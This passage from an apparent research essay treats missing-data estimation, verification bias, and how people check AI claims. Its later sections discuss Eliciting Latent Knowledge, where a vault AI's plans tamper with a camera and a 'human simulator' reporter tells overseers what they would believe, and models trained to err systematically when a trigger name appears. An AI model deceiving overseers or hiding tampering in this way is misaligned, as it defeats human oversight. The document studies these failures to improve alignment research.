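Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the *i*th singular value of the suitably scaled corner block is at most a constant times *i*^−(1+γ), so a larger γ means the singular values shrink faster. If the analyst fits all the observed blocks at once using *r* factors, the part of the error bound that comes from leaving out the remaining factors is of order *r*^(6−2γ). Doubling *r* cuts this part to a quarter when γ = 4 but quadruples it when γ = 2, which makes the guarantee useless. The single fit therefore needs γ above 3. This is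 a steep requirement, since even at γ = 3 the limit on the tenth singular value is a ten-thousandth of the limit on the first. The single fit also needs the fitted factors to be numerically stable, which the theory doesn't guarantee in general. Fitting the factors in two stages avoids both requirements, and the error goes to zero as the amount of data grows for any γ above zero.

### Panel data

Economists have long had to estimate entries that nobody could have observed. For example, an economist might want to know what California's cigarette sales would have been without its tobacco control programme. In a table of sales without the programme, with a row for each state and a column for each year, California's entries after the programme begins have a propensity of zero. The other states can serve as anchor rows and the years before the programme as anchor columns.

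This is the idea behind synthetic control, which Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced in 2003 in a study of the economic costs of conflict in the Basque Country. The classic version requires the weights on the other regions to be non-negative and to add up to one. SNN drops this requirement. If the target source in the earlier example were right on 98 per cent of hard claims, the correct weights would be 1.1 for A and −0.1 for B, which classic synthetic control would not allow.

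The column-span condition fails here if an economic shock after the programme began affected states in a way that nothing in the earlier years did. Weights fitted to the earlier years may then predict the later ones badly, even if the match before the programme was close, just as a perfect fit on easy claims doesn't guarantee a good fit on hard ones.

Panel data have a more regular mask than film ratings. In a staggered adoption design, states introduce a policy at different times and then keep it. In the table of outcomes without the policy, each state's row is therefore full until the state adopts the policy and empty afterwards. Methods built for this pattern can use the whole mask, whereas SNN uses only the block around each target entry.

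Agarwal and colleagues compared SNN with one such method, Yuling Yan and Martin Wainwright's, using one of Yan and Wainwright's own simulations. The table was 500 by 500, its rank ranged from 1 to 30, and both methods received the correct rank. Their errors were almost the same in one version of the simulation, and SNN's squared error was modestly higher in the other. SNN, the more general method, was therefore only slightly less accurate on a mask designed for the other method, although the test covered only the last entry in each table.

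### Rows and columns with no observations at all

SNN cannot start if the target's row is completely empty, because there are then no anchor columns. It also cannot start if the target's column is empty. *Optimal Transfer Learning for Missing Not-at-Random Matrix Completion* (Jalan, Jedra and colleagues, 2025) studies tables in which most rows and columns are empty. One example is a sepsis study of gene activity, with a row for each patient and a column for each gene. When a patient's sample or a gene's probe fails, the whole row or column is missing.

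They prove that no method can drive the worst-case average error in recovering such a table to zero, even if each row and each column has a 99 per cent chance of being present. Assuming low rank doesn't help, because a row with no observed entries is compatible with any latent factors.

Their remedy is a second table with the same rows and columns, such as the links between the same genes and traits in another population. The method has three steps:

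1. Extract *d* latent factors for every row and every column from the second table.
2. Use the observed entries of the target table to estimate a *d* by *d* matrix Θ, which describes how the row and column factors combine in the target table.
3. Predict each missing entry as *u*ᵀΘ*v*, where *u* and *v* are the factors of its row and column.

Only *d*² numbers (25 at rank five) have to come from the target table, however many rows and columns it has. Its empty rows need no observed entries, because their factors come from the second table.

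The researcher can sometimes choose which patients and genes to measure. Jalan and colleagues choose rows and columns that keep the largest uncertainty over all possible predictions as small as they can. In an extreme case where the second table is zero everywhere except in row 3 and column 5, the method measures only that cell, while a random choice of rows and columns would probably miss it. For their method, the largest squared error in the table is of order

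*d*²σ² log(*m* + *n*)/(*T*row × *T*col),

plus a term for errors in the factors taken from the second table. Here σ² is the variance of the noise, *m* and *n* are the table's dimensions, and *T*row and *T*col are the numbers of rows and columns chosen. Apart from the logarithm, no method can do better than the first term. Measuring more of the target table reduces that term but not the second.

The theorem requires at least 20*d* log(*m* + *n*) row choices and the same number of column choices, and the same row or column may be chosen more than once. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table of rank five, that is about 760 choices of each.

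The approach also assumes that the target table's factors are combinations of those in the second table. In the claims example, the second table might hold checks of earlier editions of the same reference works. The method can then predict the accuracy of a new edition that nobody has checked, provided the new editions share the old ones' strengths and weaknesses, in whatever proportions. It can't account for a new kind of error in that edition, because the old table has no factor for it and checks of the other new editions won't reveal it.

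## Are the facts that people verify a biased sample?

In the earlier examples about claims, we assumed that people check in a certain pattern, such as checking easy questions more often than hard ones. We need data to find out whether people do check this way, and whether the claims they check are true more often than the rest. Medical researchers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades.

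### Verification bias in medicine

Researchers measure the accuracy of a diagnostic test by comparing its results with those of a more reliable procedure, the reference standard. That procedure is often expensive or invasive, so doctors use it mainly on patients who tested positive. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed the resulting error, verification bias, in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives prostate cancer as a typical example. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose level of prostate-specific antigen exceeds a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so they learn little about cancer in men below it.

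Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A test is positive for 60 per cent of the ill patients (a sensitivity of 0.6) and negative for 90 per cent of the healthy ones (a specificity of 0.9). Doctors verify all the positive results and a random 10 per cent of the negative ones.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (all verified) | 60 | 90 |
| Negative | 40 | 810 |
| Negative and verified | 4 | 81 |

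Among the verified patients, 60 of the 64 who were ill tested positive, which suggests a sensitivity of 0.94. Of the 171 who were healthy, 81 tested negative, which suggests a specificity of 0.47. The test appears to miss almost no illness but to raise far too many false alarms.

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) removes both errors. A patient with a negative result has a 0.1 chance of verification, so each verified one counts ten times. The 4 ill patients then count as 40 and the 81 healthy ones as 810, which restores the sensitivity of 0.6 and the specificity of 0.9. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes Begg and Greenes's correction, which reaches the same values by estimating how many unverified patients are ill. Since 4 of the 85 verified patients with negative results are ill, the correction assumes the same proportion among the 765 unverified ones,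 which adds 36 ill patients to the 4.

The correction works because the doctors' choice depended only on the test result, which is on record for every patient, so the missing diagnoses are missing at random (MAR). Now suppose that doctors also consider how ill a patient looks but don't record it. They again verify 85 patients with negative results, but this time 16 of them are ill. Weighting turns the 16 into 160, and the estimated sensitivity falls to 60/220, or 0.27. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* likewise explains that the share of ill people among verified negatives is correct if referral depends only on the test result (4 in 85 here), but that this share is wrong too if referral also depends on other information about the patient (16 in 85).

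Even when the assumption holds, the estimate depends largely on four patients. If the random 10 per cent had included two ill patients instead of four, the estimated sensitivity would have been 0.75, and with six it would have been 0.5. The prostate paper concludes from its simulations that the standard corrections are inadequate when a test has few false negatives.

Doctors may also verify different patients in different ways. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 had the reference procedure, angiography, and for the other 74 the researchers relied on whether evidence of a clot appeared later. Using a better standard for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look higher than they are.

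### Selective labels in courts and banks

In the selective-labels problem, someone's decision determines whether an outcome can be observed. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) treats verification bias as its close relative in medicine. A judge setting bail wants to know whether a defendant would return to court, but can find out only for those who are released. A doctor could in principle go back and test the unverified patients, but a detained defendant never had the chance to return or stay away, so there is no outcome to check later.

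*Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) gives figures from a study that began with 200,000 cases. Judges released 69 per cent of defendants without bail, and 15 per cent of those missed court. They set bail for the other 31 per cent, of whom 45 per cent eventually got out. The rest, about 17 per cent of all defendants, stayed in jail, so the data don't show whether they would have missed court.

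The paper also reports that 9 per cent of the defendants with bail missed court. If this is a share of the whole bail group, as the wording suggests, one in five of those who got out on bail missed court, compared with 15 per cent of those released without bail. Bail gives people a financial incentive to appear, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes, so the higher rate suggests that judges set bail for riskier defendants. The 15 per cent therefore probably understates how many defendants would miss court if judges released everyone. Weighting by recorded case details would help only if judges did not also act on courtroom impressions. Analysts can fill in the missing outcomes instead, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method depends on assumptions nobody can verify.

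Lenders have the same problem. The German bank in Bücker's study rejected more than half of its applicants, and 4.2 per cent of the loans it granted ended in default. If the bank was better than chance at choosing borrowers, the rejected applicants would have defaulted more often, but the records don't show how much more often. The default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7 per cent, if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, to 61 per cent, if all of them would have.

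### Uneven recording in knowledge bases

A knowledge base stores facts in a fixed form, such as that one person is the father of another. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (Galárraga, 2016) reports that between 69 and 99 per cent of the entities in popular knowledge bases lack at least one property that other entities in the same class have. In 2016, Wikidata, a large public knowledge base, listed a father for only 2 per cent of the people in it, according to figures cited in *Demand-Weighted Completeness Prediction for a Knowledge Base* (2018).

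These gaps are not entirely random. For some relations, Galárraga could predict where a knowledge base was complete with up to 100 per cent precision. *Class Cardinality Comparison as a Fermi Problem* (Ghosh et al., 2023) attributes the unbalanced coverage partly to reporting bias, since people write about some things more than others. Famous people's fathers are probably recorded more often than other people's, but the figures above are not broken down by fame, so they don't measure how strongly recording favours the famous.

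Knowledge bases also select statements by truth, like the fact-checker who records a claim only when it turns out to be true. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) explains that they store only some of the true statements in their field, so a missing statement may be false or may be true but unrecorded. Someone who checks an AI system's claims against a knowledge base can confirm the ones that match, but often can't tell whether the others are false.

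### Four reasons to check a claim

Doctors, judges and lenders follow fairly stable rules, but people using a chatbot or coding assistant can check whatever they like. Their reasons for checking affect which way the verified claims are biased.

| Reason for checking | Accuracy among verified claims, compared with all claims |
|---|---|
| It is cheap to check | Too high, if claims with easily available evidence are more often true |
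| It is familiar | Too high, if the system does better on well-documented topics; too low, if people who know a topic mainly record the errors they notice |
| It looks suspicious | Too low, if suspicion is any guide to error |
| Much depends on it | Too high or too low, depending on whether important claims are more or less accurate than others |

One person may have several of these reasons at once, and the biases they cause can cancel out. The average would then be right by luck, but the estimates for particular kinds of claims could still be wrong.

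#### Cost

People seldom make checks that take effort. In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues recruited 303 people to ask a chatbot their own questions, and tracked whether they used the mouse to check its citations (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8 per cent. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems (*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 2026). Even with ChatGPT, where engagement was highest, the click rate was only about 12 per cent. Twelve students are too few for a reliable rate, but both studies suggest that people leave most citations unopened.

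Researchers who write code also favour quick checks. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey, each describing one task and how the respondent judged the AI's output. In 52.8 per cent of the accounts, respondents ran the code. About 3 per cent mentioned automated tests and 2 per cent mentioned review by another person. Running code reveals a crash, but a wrong formula can still produce a plausible number, so code, like the lung scans, can look verified when it still contains an error.

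These studies support the assumption that the effort needed to check a claim affects whether people check it, but none of them shows whether claims that are easier to check are also more often true.

#### Suspicion

Participants in the citation experiment gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. This fits the idea that suspicion leads people to check, but what participants found when they checked may also have lowered their trust.

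*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal (2026)* gives more direct evidence, because the researchers knew which answers were correct. Participants could follow links or search the internet before deciding whether to rely on an AI system's answer, and the conditions differed in how the system displayed its uncertainty. In one condition, participants did less outside checking when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. Wrong answers were therefore overrepresented among those checked in that condition, so the accuracy of the checked answers would understate the system's overall accuracy, which is the opposite of the bias that easy checks would produce.

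In ordinary conversations, the wording of an answer seems to have little to do with whether people question it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of them. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the probability of a request for support, relative to acceptance, was 10 per cent higher, and that of a dispute was 4 per cent higher. The features of the answer predicted users' reactions only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.551, where chance is 0.5).

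Two large gaps in these data are that Biswas and Lin could not see checks made outside the chat and did not measure whether the answers were true. A language model classified the replies, and only one person reviewed a sample of its labels. The study does show that scrutiny is clustered. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the tenth with the most scrutiny had rates of about 71 per cent or more. Methods that assume independent observations would therefore understate the uncertainty of an estimate based on such checks.

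#### Stakes

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 regular AI users in the United States in May 2025. When asked what motivates them to double-check, 58.5 per cent chose wanting accurate information for themselves, 52.2 per cent chose wanting to be accurate before sharing it, and 38.9 per cent chose high stakes. Developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) also said they review code bound for production more strictly than internal or experimental code.

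Self-reports from another survey are more mixed. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about coding agents, which ask for permission before taking certain actions. Of these developers, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets or other sensitive files, at 21 per cent, and highest for using the internet or connected tools, at 36 per cent, which suggests more care with some sensitive actions. But the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types without close review more often than the other developers did.

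Both results can be true, because a person may take more care over a risky action than a routine one even if people in risky jobs are no more careful overall. However, the sample was not random, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing careless, duplicate and otherwise unusable responses. The survey also relied on developers' self-reports rather than observations of their behavior.

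How often people say they check depends heavily on what they are asked. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 94.7 per cent reported verifying answers at least some of the time but not always. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites an industry survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content. An analyst can't get propensities from figures like these because they count people who ever or usually check, rather than claims that someone has checked.

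#### Familiarity

The evidence on familiarity is the thinnest. The survey by Warren and colleagues did not offer it as a reason for checking, so it cannot show how common that reason is. O'Brien and colleagues measured programming experience, which is related to familiarity, and found that it made little difference to how people evaluated AI-generated code. But all their respondents described code they had chosen to discuss, so the study does not show whether they would have skipped unfamiliar code.

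Biswas and Lin found that conversations with unusually heavy scrutiny were more common in technical help (14.0 per cent) and information seeking (12.4 per cent) than in writing (5.2 per cent). These are differences between topics, though, and a user can be an expert or a beginner in any of them.

### Items that people skip or cannot resolve

A person may choose a claim to check and still get no result, because they skip it, give up or find that the evidence does not settle it.

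Some people decline to answer because an item is ambiguous. In *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026) model this for annotators who sort items into categories, and test their method on consumer complaints with records of when human workers declined. They assume that the chance of an answer depends on the item's recorded features, but that among items with the same features, it does not depend on the correct category. If so, an analyst can estimate this chance for every item and use weights to correct for the skipped ones. The assumption fails if one category is harder to recognise for reasons that the features do not capture.

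A skipped item can also look like a disagreement. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, examined the emotion labels that three research assistants gave to 1,677 passages from a Hemingway novel. Two assistants named an emotion in 1,593 and 1,369 passages, but the third in only 184. The assistants could mark a passage as having no emotion, so a blank does not mean that the passage has none. An analyst who treats blanks as judgements would count many of them as disagreements with the other two assistants. The records do not show why the third assistant left so many blanks, so the 184 passages may not be typical of the book.

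Testing people on items with known answers may not show how often they cannot decide. In *Hard or Mislabeled? (2026)*, one volunteer judged whether 450 images had the right labels and marked 126 (28 per cent) as unclear. The volunteer left only one of the 30 control images undecided, compared with about 30 per cent of the other 420. Two earlier projects had agreed on the controls' true labels. Most of the other images came from collections of difficult images, which explains some of the gap, but choosing controls on which earlier checkers agreed also favours images that people can judge. The volunteer also made mistakes on the controls, accepting 29 per cent of the wrong labels on which they reached a decision.

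Failure to resolve a citation can be a sign that it is fabricated. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four language models for references to support 144 claims and looked up the resulting 17,443 citations automatically in two databases. Depending on the model and instructions, between 36 and 61 per cent remained unresolved. An audit of 100 citations indicated that a substantial fraction of the unresolved ones were fabricated. A search can find only articles that exist, and it may miss some of those because the database is incomplete. Dropping the unresolved citations would therefore make the models look more reliable than they are. This is selection on the realised value, because whether the check gives a result depends on whether the citation is real.

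### An example with 1,000 claims

Suppose an AI system makes 700 claims that are easy to check, of which 95 per cent are true, and 300 that are hard to check, of which 60 per cent are true. People check a random 30 per cent of the easy claims and a random 2 per cent of the hard ones.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| True claims | 665 | 180 | 845 |
| Checked claims | 210 | 6 | 216 |
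| Expected true claims among those checked | 199.5 | 3.6 | 203.1 |

Of the checked claims, 203.1/216, or 94 per cent, are true, compared with 84.5 per cent of all claims. These rates are invented, because none of the studies above measured both checking and truth for people's everyday use of AI. Other rates could reverse the bias. If people instead acted on suspicion and checked 40 per cent of the false claims but only 10 per cent of the true ones, about 58 per cent of the checked claims would be true.

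If the analyst knows whether each of the 1,000 claims is easy or hard, including those nobody checked, reweighting can correct the first estimate. Each checked easy claim counts 3.33 times and each checked hard claim 50 times, which gives 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 = 84.5 per cent on average. People should label the claims before checking them, since otherwise they may call a claim hard because they failed to resolve it.

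The corrected estimate is very unstable, because only six claims represent all 300 hard ones. Each of the six moves the estimate by 5 percentage points, so it is about 81.5 per cent if three are true and 86.5 if four are. In about one case in 21, all six are true and the estimate is 96.5, which is worse than the unweighted 94. The standard deviation is about 6 points, nearly all of it from the hard claims. If all six came from one conversation about one topic, they would probably be an even poorer guide to the other 294.

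Reweighting doesn't help if people check only the hard claims they can resolve. Suppose they can resolve 150 of the 300 hard claims, and that 90 per cent of those are true but only 30 per cent of the other 150 are. Then 60 per cent of the hard claims are true, but the estimate from the checked ones is 90 per cent. The weighted estimate for all claims is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 = 93.5 per cent, almost the same as without weights. Checking all 150 resolvable claims instead of six would make the estimate less noisy but leave it at 93.5 per cent.

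The error could also go the other way. A single counterexample can refute some general claims that no amount of checking would confirm, so false claims may be easier to resolve. If 30 per cent of the resolvable hard claims and 90 per cent of the unresolvable ones were true, the estimate would be 75.5 per cent. An analyst who sees only the completed checks cannot tell how far the unresolved claims differ from the resolved ones. If people try to check all 300 hard claims and also record their failures, the analyst can at least calculate worst-case bounds. In the version with the 93.5 per cent estimate, these bounds run from 80 to 95 per cent, assuming 95 per cent of the easy claims are true.

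## What do checks on easy facts leave undetermined in a model?

AI developers also train models on verified facts, then ask the models about claims nobody has checked. Even if every check is correct, the checked facts may not determine which rule the model learns.

### Two rules that agree on every checked claim

A model that answers every checked question correctly could be following the rule "say what is true" or the rule "say what the checker would believe".

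| Claim | True? | Would the checker believe it? | Checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 3 = 51 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lima is the capital of Chile | No | No | Yes |
| The camera shows what is really in the vault | No | Yes | No |
| A new drug causes no harm after ten years | Yes | No | No |

The rules give the same answers in the first two rows and opposite answers in the last two. Suppose people can check 700 of 1,000 claims and are always right about those, but would be wrong about 120 of the other 300. The belief rule then gives the correct answer for 88 per cent of all claims, but both rules score 100 per cent in any test on checked claims.

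*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can also produce footage that looks good. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a reporter, an added part that uses this computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

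The obvious way to train the reporter is on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened. Two reporters would do equally well on them:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms and answers from that.
- The **human simulator** takes only the footage and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

If people label every training scene correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on those scenes, so they have the same training error. They differ when a plan is too complicated for people to follow. If such a plan includes tampering that leaves no visible trace, the direct translator reports the tampering and the human simulator does not.

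Mistakes in the labels can make the problem worse by favouring the human simulator. If people make the same kind of mistake in 1 per cent of 10,000 training scenes, the direct translator disagrees with 100 labels, while the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and disagrees with none. With 100,000 scenes, the direct translator disagrees with 1,000. More labels of this kind therefore increase the human simulator's advantage, unless the mistakes are random slips that neither reporter can predict.

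Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method would fail, so their argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely this is. They also found it initially plausible that the reporter would learn to translate, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

Attempts to favour the direct translator have met similar counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. Whenever the footage fits several situations, the simulator picks one at random and answers as if it were the real one. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state but contain no extra information about the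 vault.

### Why consistency may not separate the rules

A developer could also require the model's answers to be consistent. For example, if the model labels a claim true, it must label the claim's negation false. This helps when unchecked claims follow logically from checked ones. A developer who has checked that Ana is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cleo doesn't need to check that Ana is older than Cleo, because any consistent rule that matches the first two facts must also match the third.

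But many unchecked claims neither follow from the checked ones nor contradict them. If the camera footage is fake but the checker believes it is genuine, the truth rule labels "the footage is fake" true and "the footage is genuine" false, and the belief rule reverses both labels. Both sets of labels are consistent, and checking another thousand capital cities doesn't help to choose between the rules. A consistency check can detect the belief rule only if the checker's own beliefs contradict each other, as they might when the checker accepts some axioms but disbelieves a theorem that follows from them because it seems too strange.

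People's answers can be consistent without being accurate. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which five people labelled examples for a task that pretrained models do far better than humans. Their labels were perfectly consistent, but on the test examples only 60 per cent were right.

### How far the matrix analogy goes

Like the two sources, the truth rule and the belief rule match on easy claims but can differ widely on hard ones. Weighting can't help, because claims that nobody can check have a propensity of zero. For the sources, one mixed claim was enough to recover the missing scores, but only because the table had rank two. Nobody has shown that a language model's answers form a low-rank table, or that the hard claims are combinations of the easy ones, so the theorems about recovering missing entries don't apply to the model's answers.

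The span condition has an exact counterpart for a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a text). The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to score whether a claim is true. If the activations for a hard claim are not a linear combination of those for the easy claims, different sets of weights can give identical scores to every easy claim and different scores to the hard one. This follows from linear algebra, so it holds for any model. Which set the probe ends up with depends on the training method, which may, for instance, penalize large weights. Experiments are needed to show whether those weights also work on hard claims.

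### From easy questions to hard ones

The results have been better than the counterexamples might suggest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared three versions of a language model on hard questions. They gave one version easy examples with answers, another hard examples with answers, and the third no examples. They then calculated the share of the benefit of hard examples that the easy ones provided:

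(easy − none) / (hard − none).

If accuracy on the hard questions is 50 per cent without examples, 60 per cent with hard examples and 58 per cent with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80 per cent of the gap.

The questions came from four collections covering science, mathematics and general knowledge. Hase and colleagues measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. With eight or ten easy examples in the prompt, Llama-2-70b, an open model, recovered between 70 and 100 per cent of the gap. For college science questions, high-school examples worked as well as college ones. The result also held for smaller models and for most other training methods, although easy examples did less well when the researchers fine-tuned the model on school mathematics problems.

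Easy examples can be the better choice because people make fewer mistakes when labelling them. On the high-school and college questions, easy examples gave better results once 10 per cent of the easy labels and 20 per cent of the hard ones were wrong.

A wider gap in difficulty reduced the benefit. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples provided 74 per cent of the benefit of college-level examples, and a few third-grade examples still provided 57 per cent. Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, rather than teaching it new skills.

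In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used easy problems to train an evaluator, a model that judges whether solutions are correct. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than finding one, so an evaluator might generalize further beyond its training data than a problem solver. They took competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty, trained the evaluator on levels 1 to 3, and used it to score attempts at all five. They used the scores to help choose among many solutions and, separately, as the reward for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the solver to produce solutions that score well.

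In the main results, a solver with 7 billion parameters scored 34.0 per cent after reinforcement learning, and one with 34 billion that chose among 1,024 solutions scored 52.5 per cent. The previous best result for reinforcement learning, from a model trained on all levels, was 33.0 per cent. These figures cover all five levels, but the table separates easy and hard problems for the smaller solver, which Sun and colleagues trained on two collections of worked solutions.

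| Training | Easy problems correct | Hard problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, easy solutions | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath, easy solutions | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| MetaMath, solutions at all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% |

Most of the improvement was on easy problems. The percentages imply that 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so reinforcement learning added only seven correct answers to hard problems with PRM800K and three with MetaMath. These gains are too small to show much about how far the evaluator's judgement extends. On hard problems, the solver trained on MetaMath solutions at all levels did no better than the two trained on easy ones, which suggests that leaving out hard solutions did little harm.

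Choosing among solutions produced clearer gains, and Sun and colleagues found that these were larger on harder problems. They saw similar gains in programming, where an evaluator trained on introductory exercises chose among 16 programs for each harder task. For the larger model, this raised the share of fully correct programs from 6.0 to 10.7 per cent on interview questions and from 1 to 3 per cent on competition questions.

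In all these experiments, the labels for hard questions are missing. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues studied weak-to-strong generalisation, in which those labels are present but unreliable. They trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one, and the strong model often did better than its teacher. This is closer to the case in which people confidently mislabel hard scenes, because the strong model could learn to copy the teacher's mistakes and must ignore wrong labels to succeed.

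### Models trained to give wrong answers

A direct test of the two rules needs questions where they lead to different answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such questions by training models to make systematic mistakes when the prompt contained the name Bob and to answer correctly when it contained the name Alice. In one of the 12 data sets, the models judge sums, and when the prompt contains Bob, they accept a result if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained eight base models separately on each data set, which gave 96 models.

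They then trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only Alice's prompts, and tested them on the hardest quarter, using only Bob's. On the training questions, the correct answer was also the answer the model would give, so the labels could not show which of the two a probe had learned to detect.

The best probe mostly tracked the correct answer, with an AUC of 0.79, where chance is 0.5. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53 and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best probe was about three-quarters of the way from the lower score to the higher. That fraction ranged from 40 per cent on a set of science questions to 92 per cent on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, excluding two data sets in which the two reference scores were almost equal.

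A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the result also depended on which layer the researchers probed. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while some on later layers tracked what the model would say. Both kinds were trained on the same labels, so the labels alone did not determine which rule a probe learned.

Two of the methods used consistency instead of labels, looking for a pattern in the activations that separates each statement from its negation. With Alice's easy questions, both recovered 54 per cent of the difference. Their main advantage should have been that they could also use hard questions without labels, but with all the questions, including the hard ones and Bob's, they recovered only 15 and 36 per cent.

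This is good evidence that a probe trained on easy cases can find the truth when the model's own answers are wrong. But the researchers knew the correct answers to the hard questions and trained the models to give them under Alice's name. A model that had learned only from people's beliefs might not represent the truth about hard questions as clearly. Bob's mistakes also followed simple rules, while a checker's false beliefs about hard claims might look much more like the truth.

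### When another feature is easier to find

Recent work has tested what happens when a data set contains another pattern that is easier to detect than truth. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced a method that chooses labels for a set of examples so that they are logically consistent and as easy as possible for the model to predict from one another. For small training sets, models trained on these labels have matched models trained on correct ones. To find the method's limits, the researchers used it to compare pairs of poems according to the taste of an imaginary reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. It did no better than guessing, as they expected. The model had a concept of a good poem, but nothing in the examples indicated this reader's preference.

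In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods that use either easy labels or none. In one task, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. They added a distracting feature to one of the two at random. When the prompt stated that a character agreed with that solution, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The feature that lowered accuracy most, the character's opinion, is a simple version of the checker's belief.

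In another task, the models judged political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, and the exceptions were methods that combined many probes.

The easy-to-hard method in these tests was a probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. Its one notable success was telling safe from malicious sequences of computer commands. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training commands were safe, no other method had an AUC above 0.75, because the methods that learned from those commands had few or no malicious examples. The number probe didn't use the training commands, and its AUC was 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 with a model of 8 billion.

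Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with statements of political values, which have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics problems and middling scores to the value statements. Some methods had an AUC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but all of them were about as confident on the value statements, so high confidence did not indicate that a question had an answer the model could find.

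Combining easy labels with consistency helped in some tests but not reliably. The tests did not include fine-tuning, which worked well for Hase and colleagues, and the models had to judge each statement without writing out reasoning. Training a probe only on number comparisons is also a narrow form of easy supervision. More varied easy questions might work better, although adding some other simple data sets made little difference in a preliminary test. The results show that success on ordinary benchmarks may not carry over to data with a strong distracting feature, and that a developer without correct labels would get no warning of the failure.

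### Hard questions with known answers

The successes are all limited to questions whose answers researchers know, because they can't score a test otherwise. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems. Mallen and colleagues say that experiments on questions that human experts can't answer would be impractical, because there would be nothing to score the answers against.

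The hard test questions are a sample of questions whose answers people have verified. A college physics question, for example, is hard for a third-grader, but its answer is in a textbook. In missing-data terms, the researchers hid some observed entries and predicted them from others, which does not show how well they could predict entries that nobody could ever observe.

The results of Hase and colleagues count against the rule "say what someone with third-grade science would believe", because a model following it would do badly on college questions. They do not count against "say what an expert would believe", because the researchers scored the model against experts' answers. A model trained largely on text by educated people could have learned either the expert rule or "say what is true", and would get the same score with both.

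The models may also have seen the test questions during pretraining. Hase and colleagues could not rule this out, so some of the apparent transfer from easy to hard questions could be memorization.

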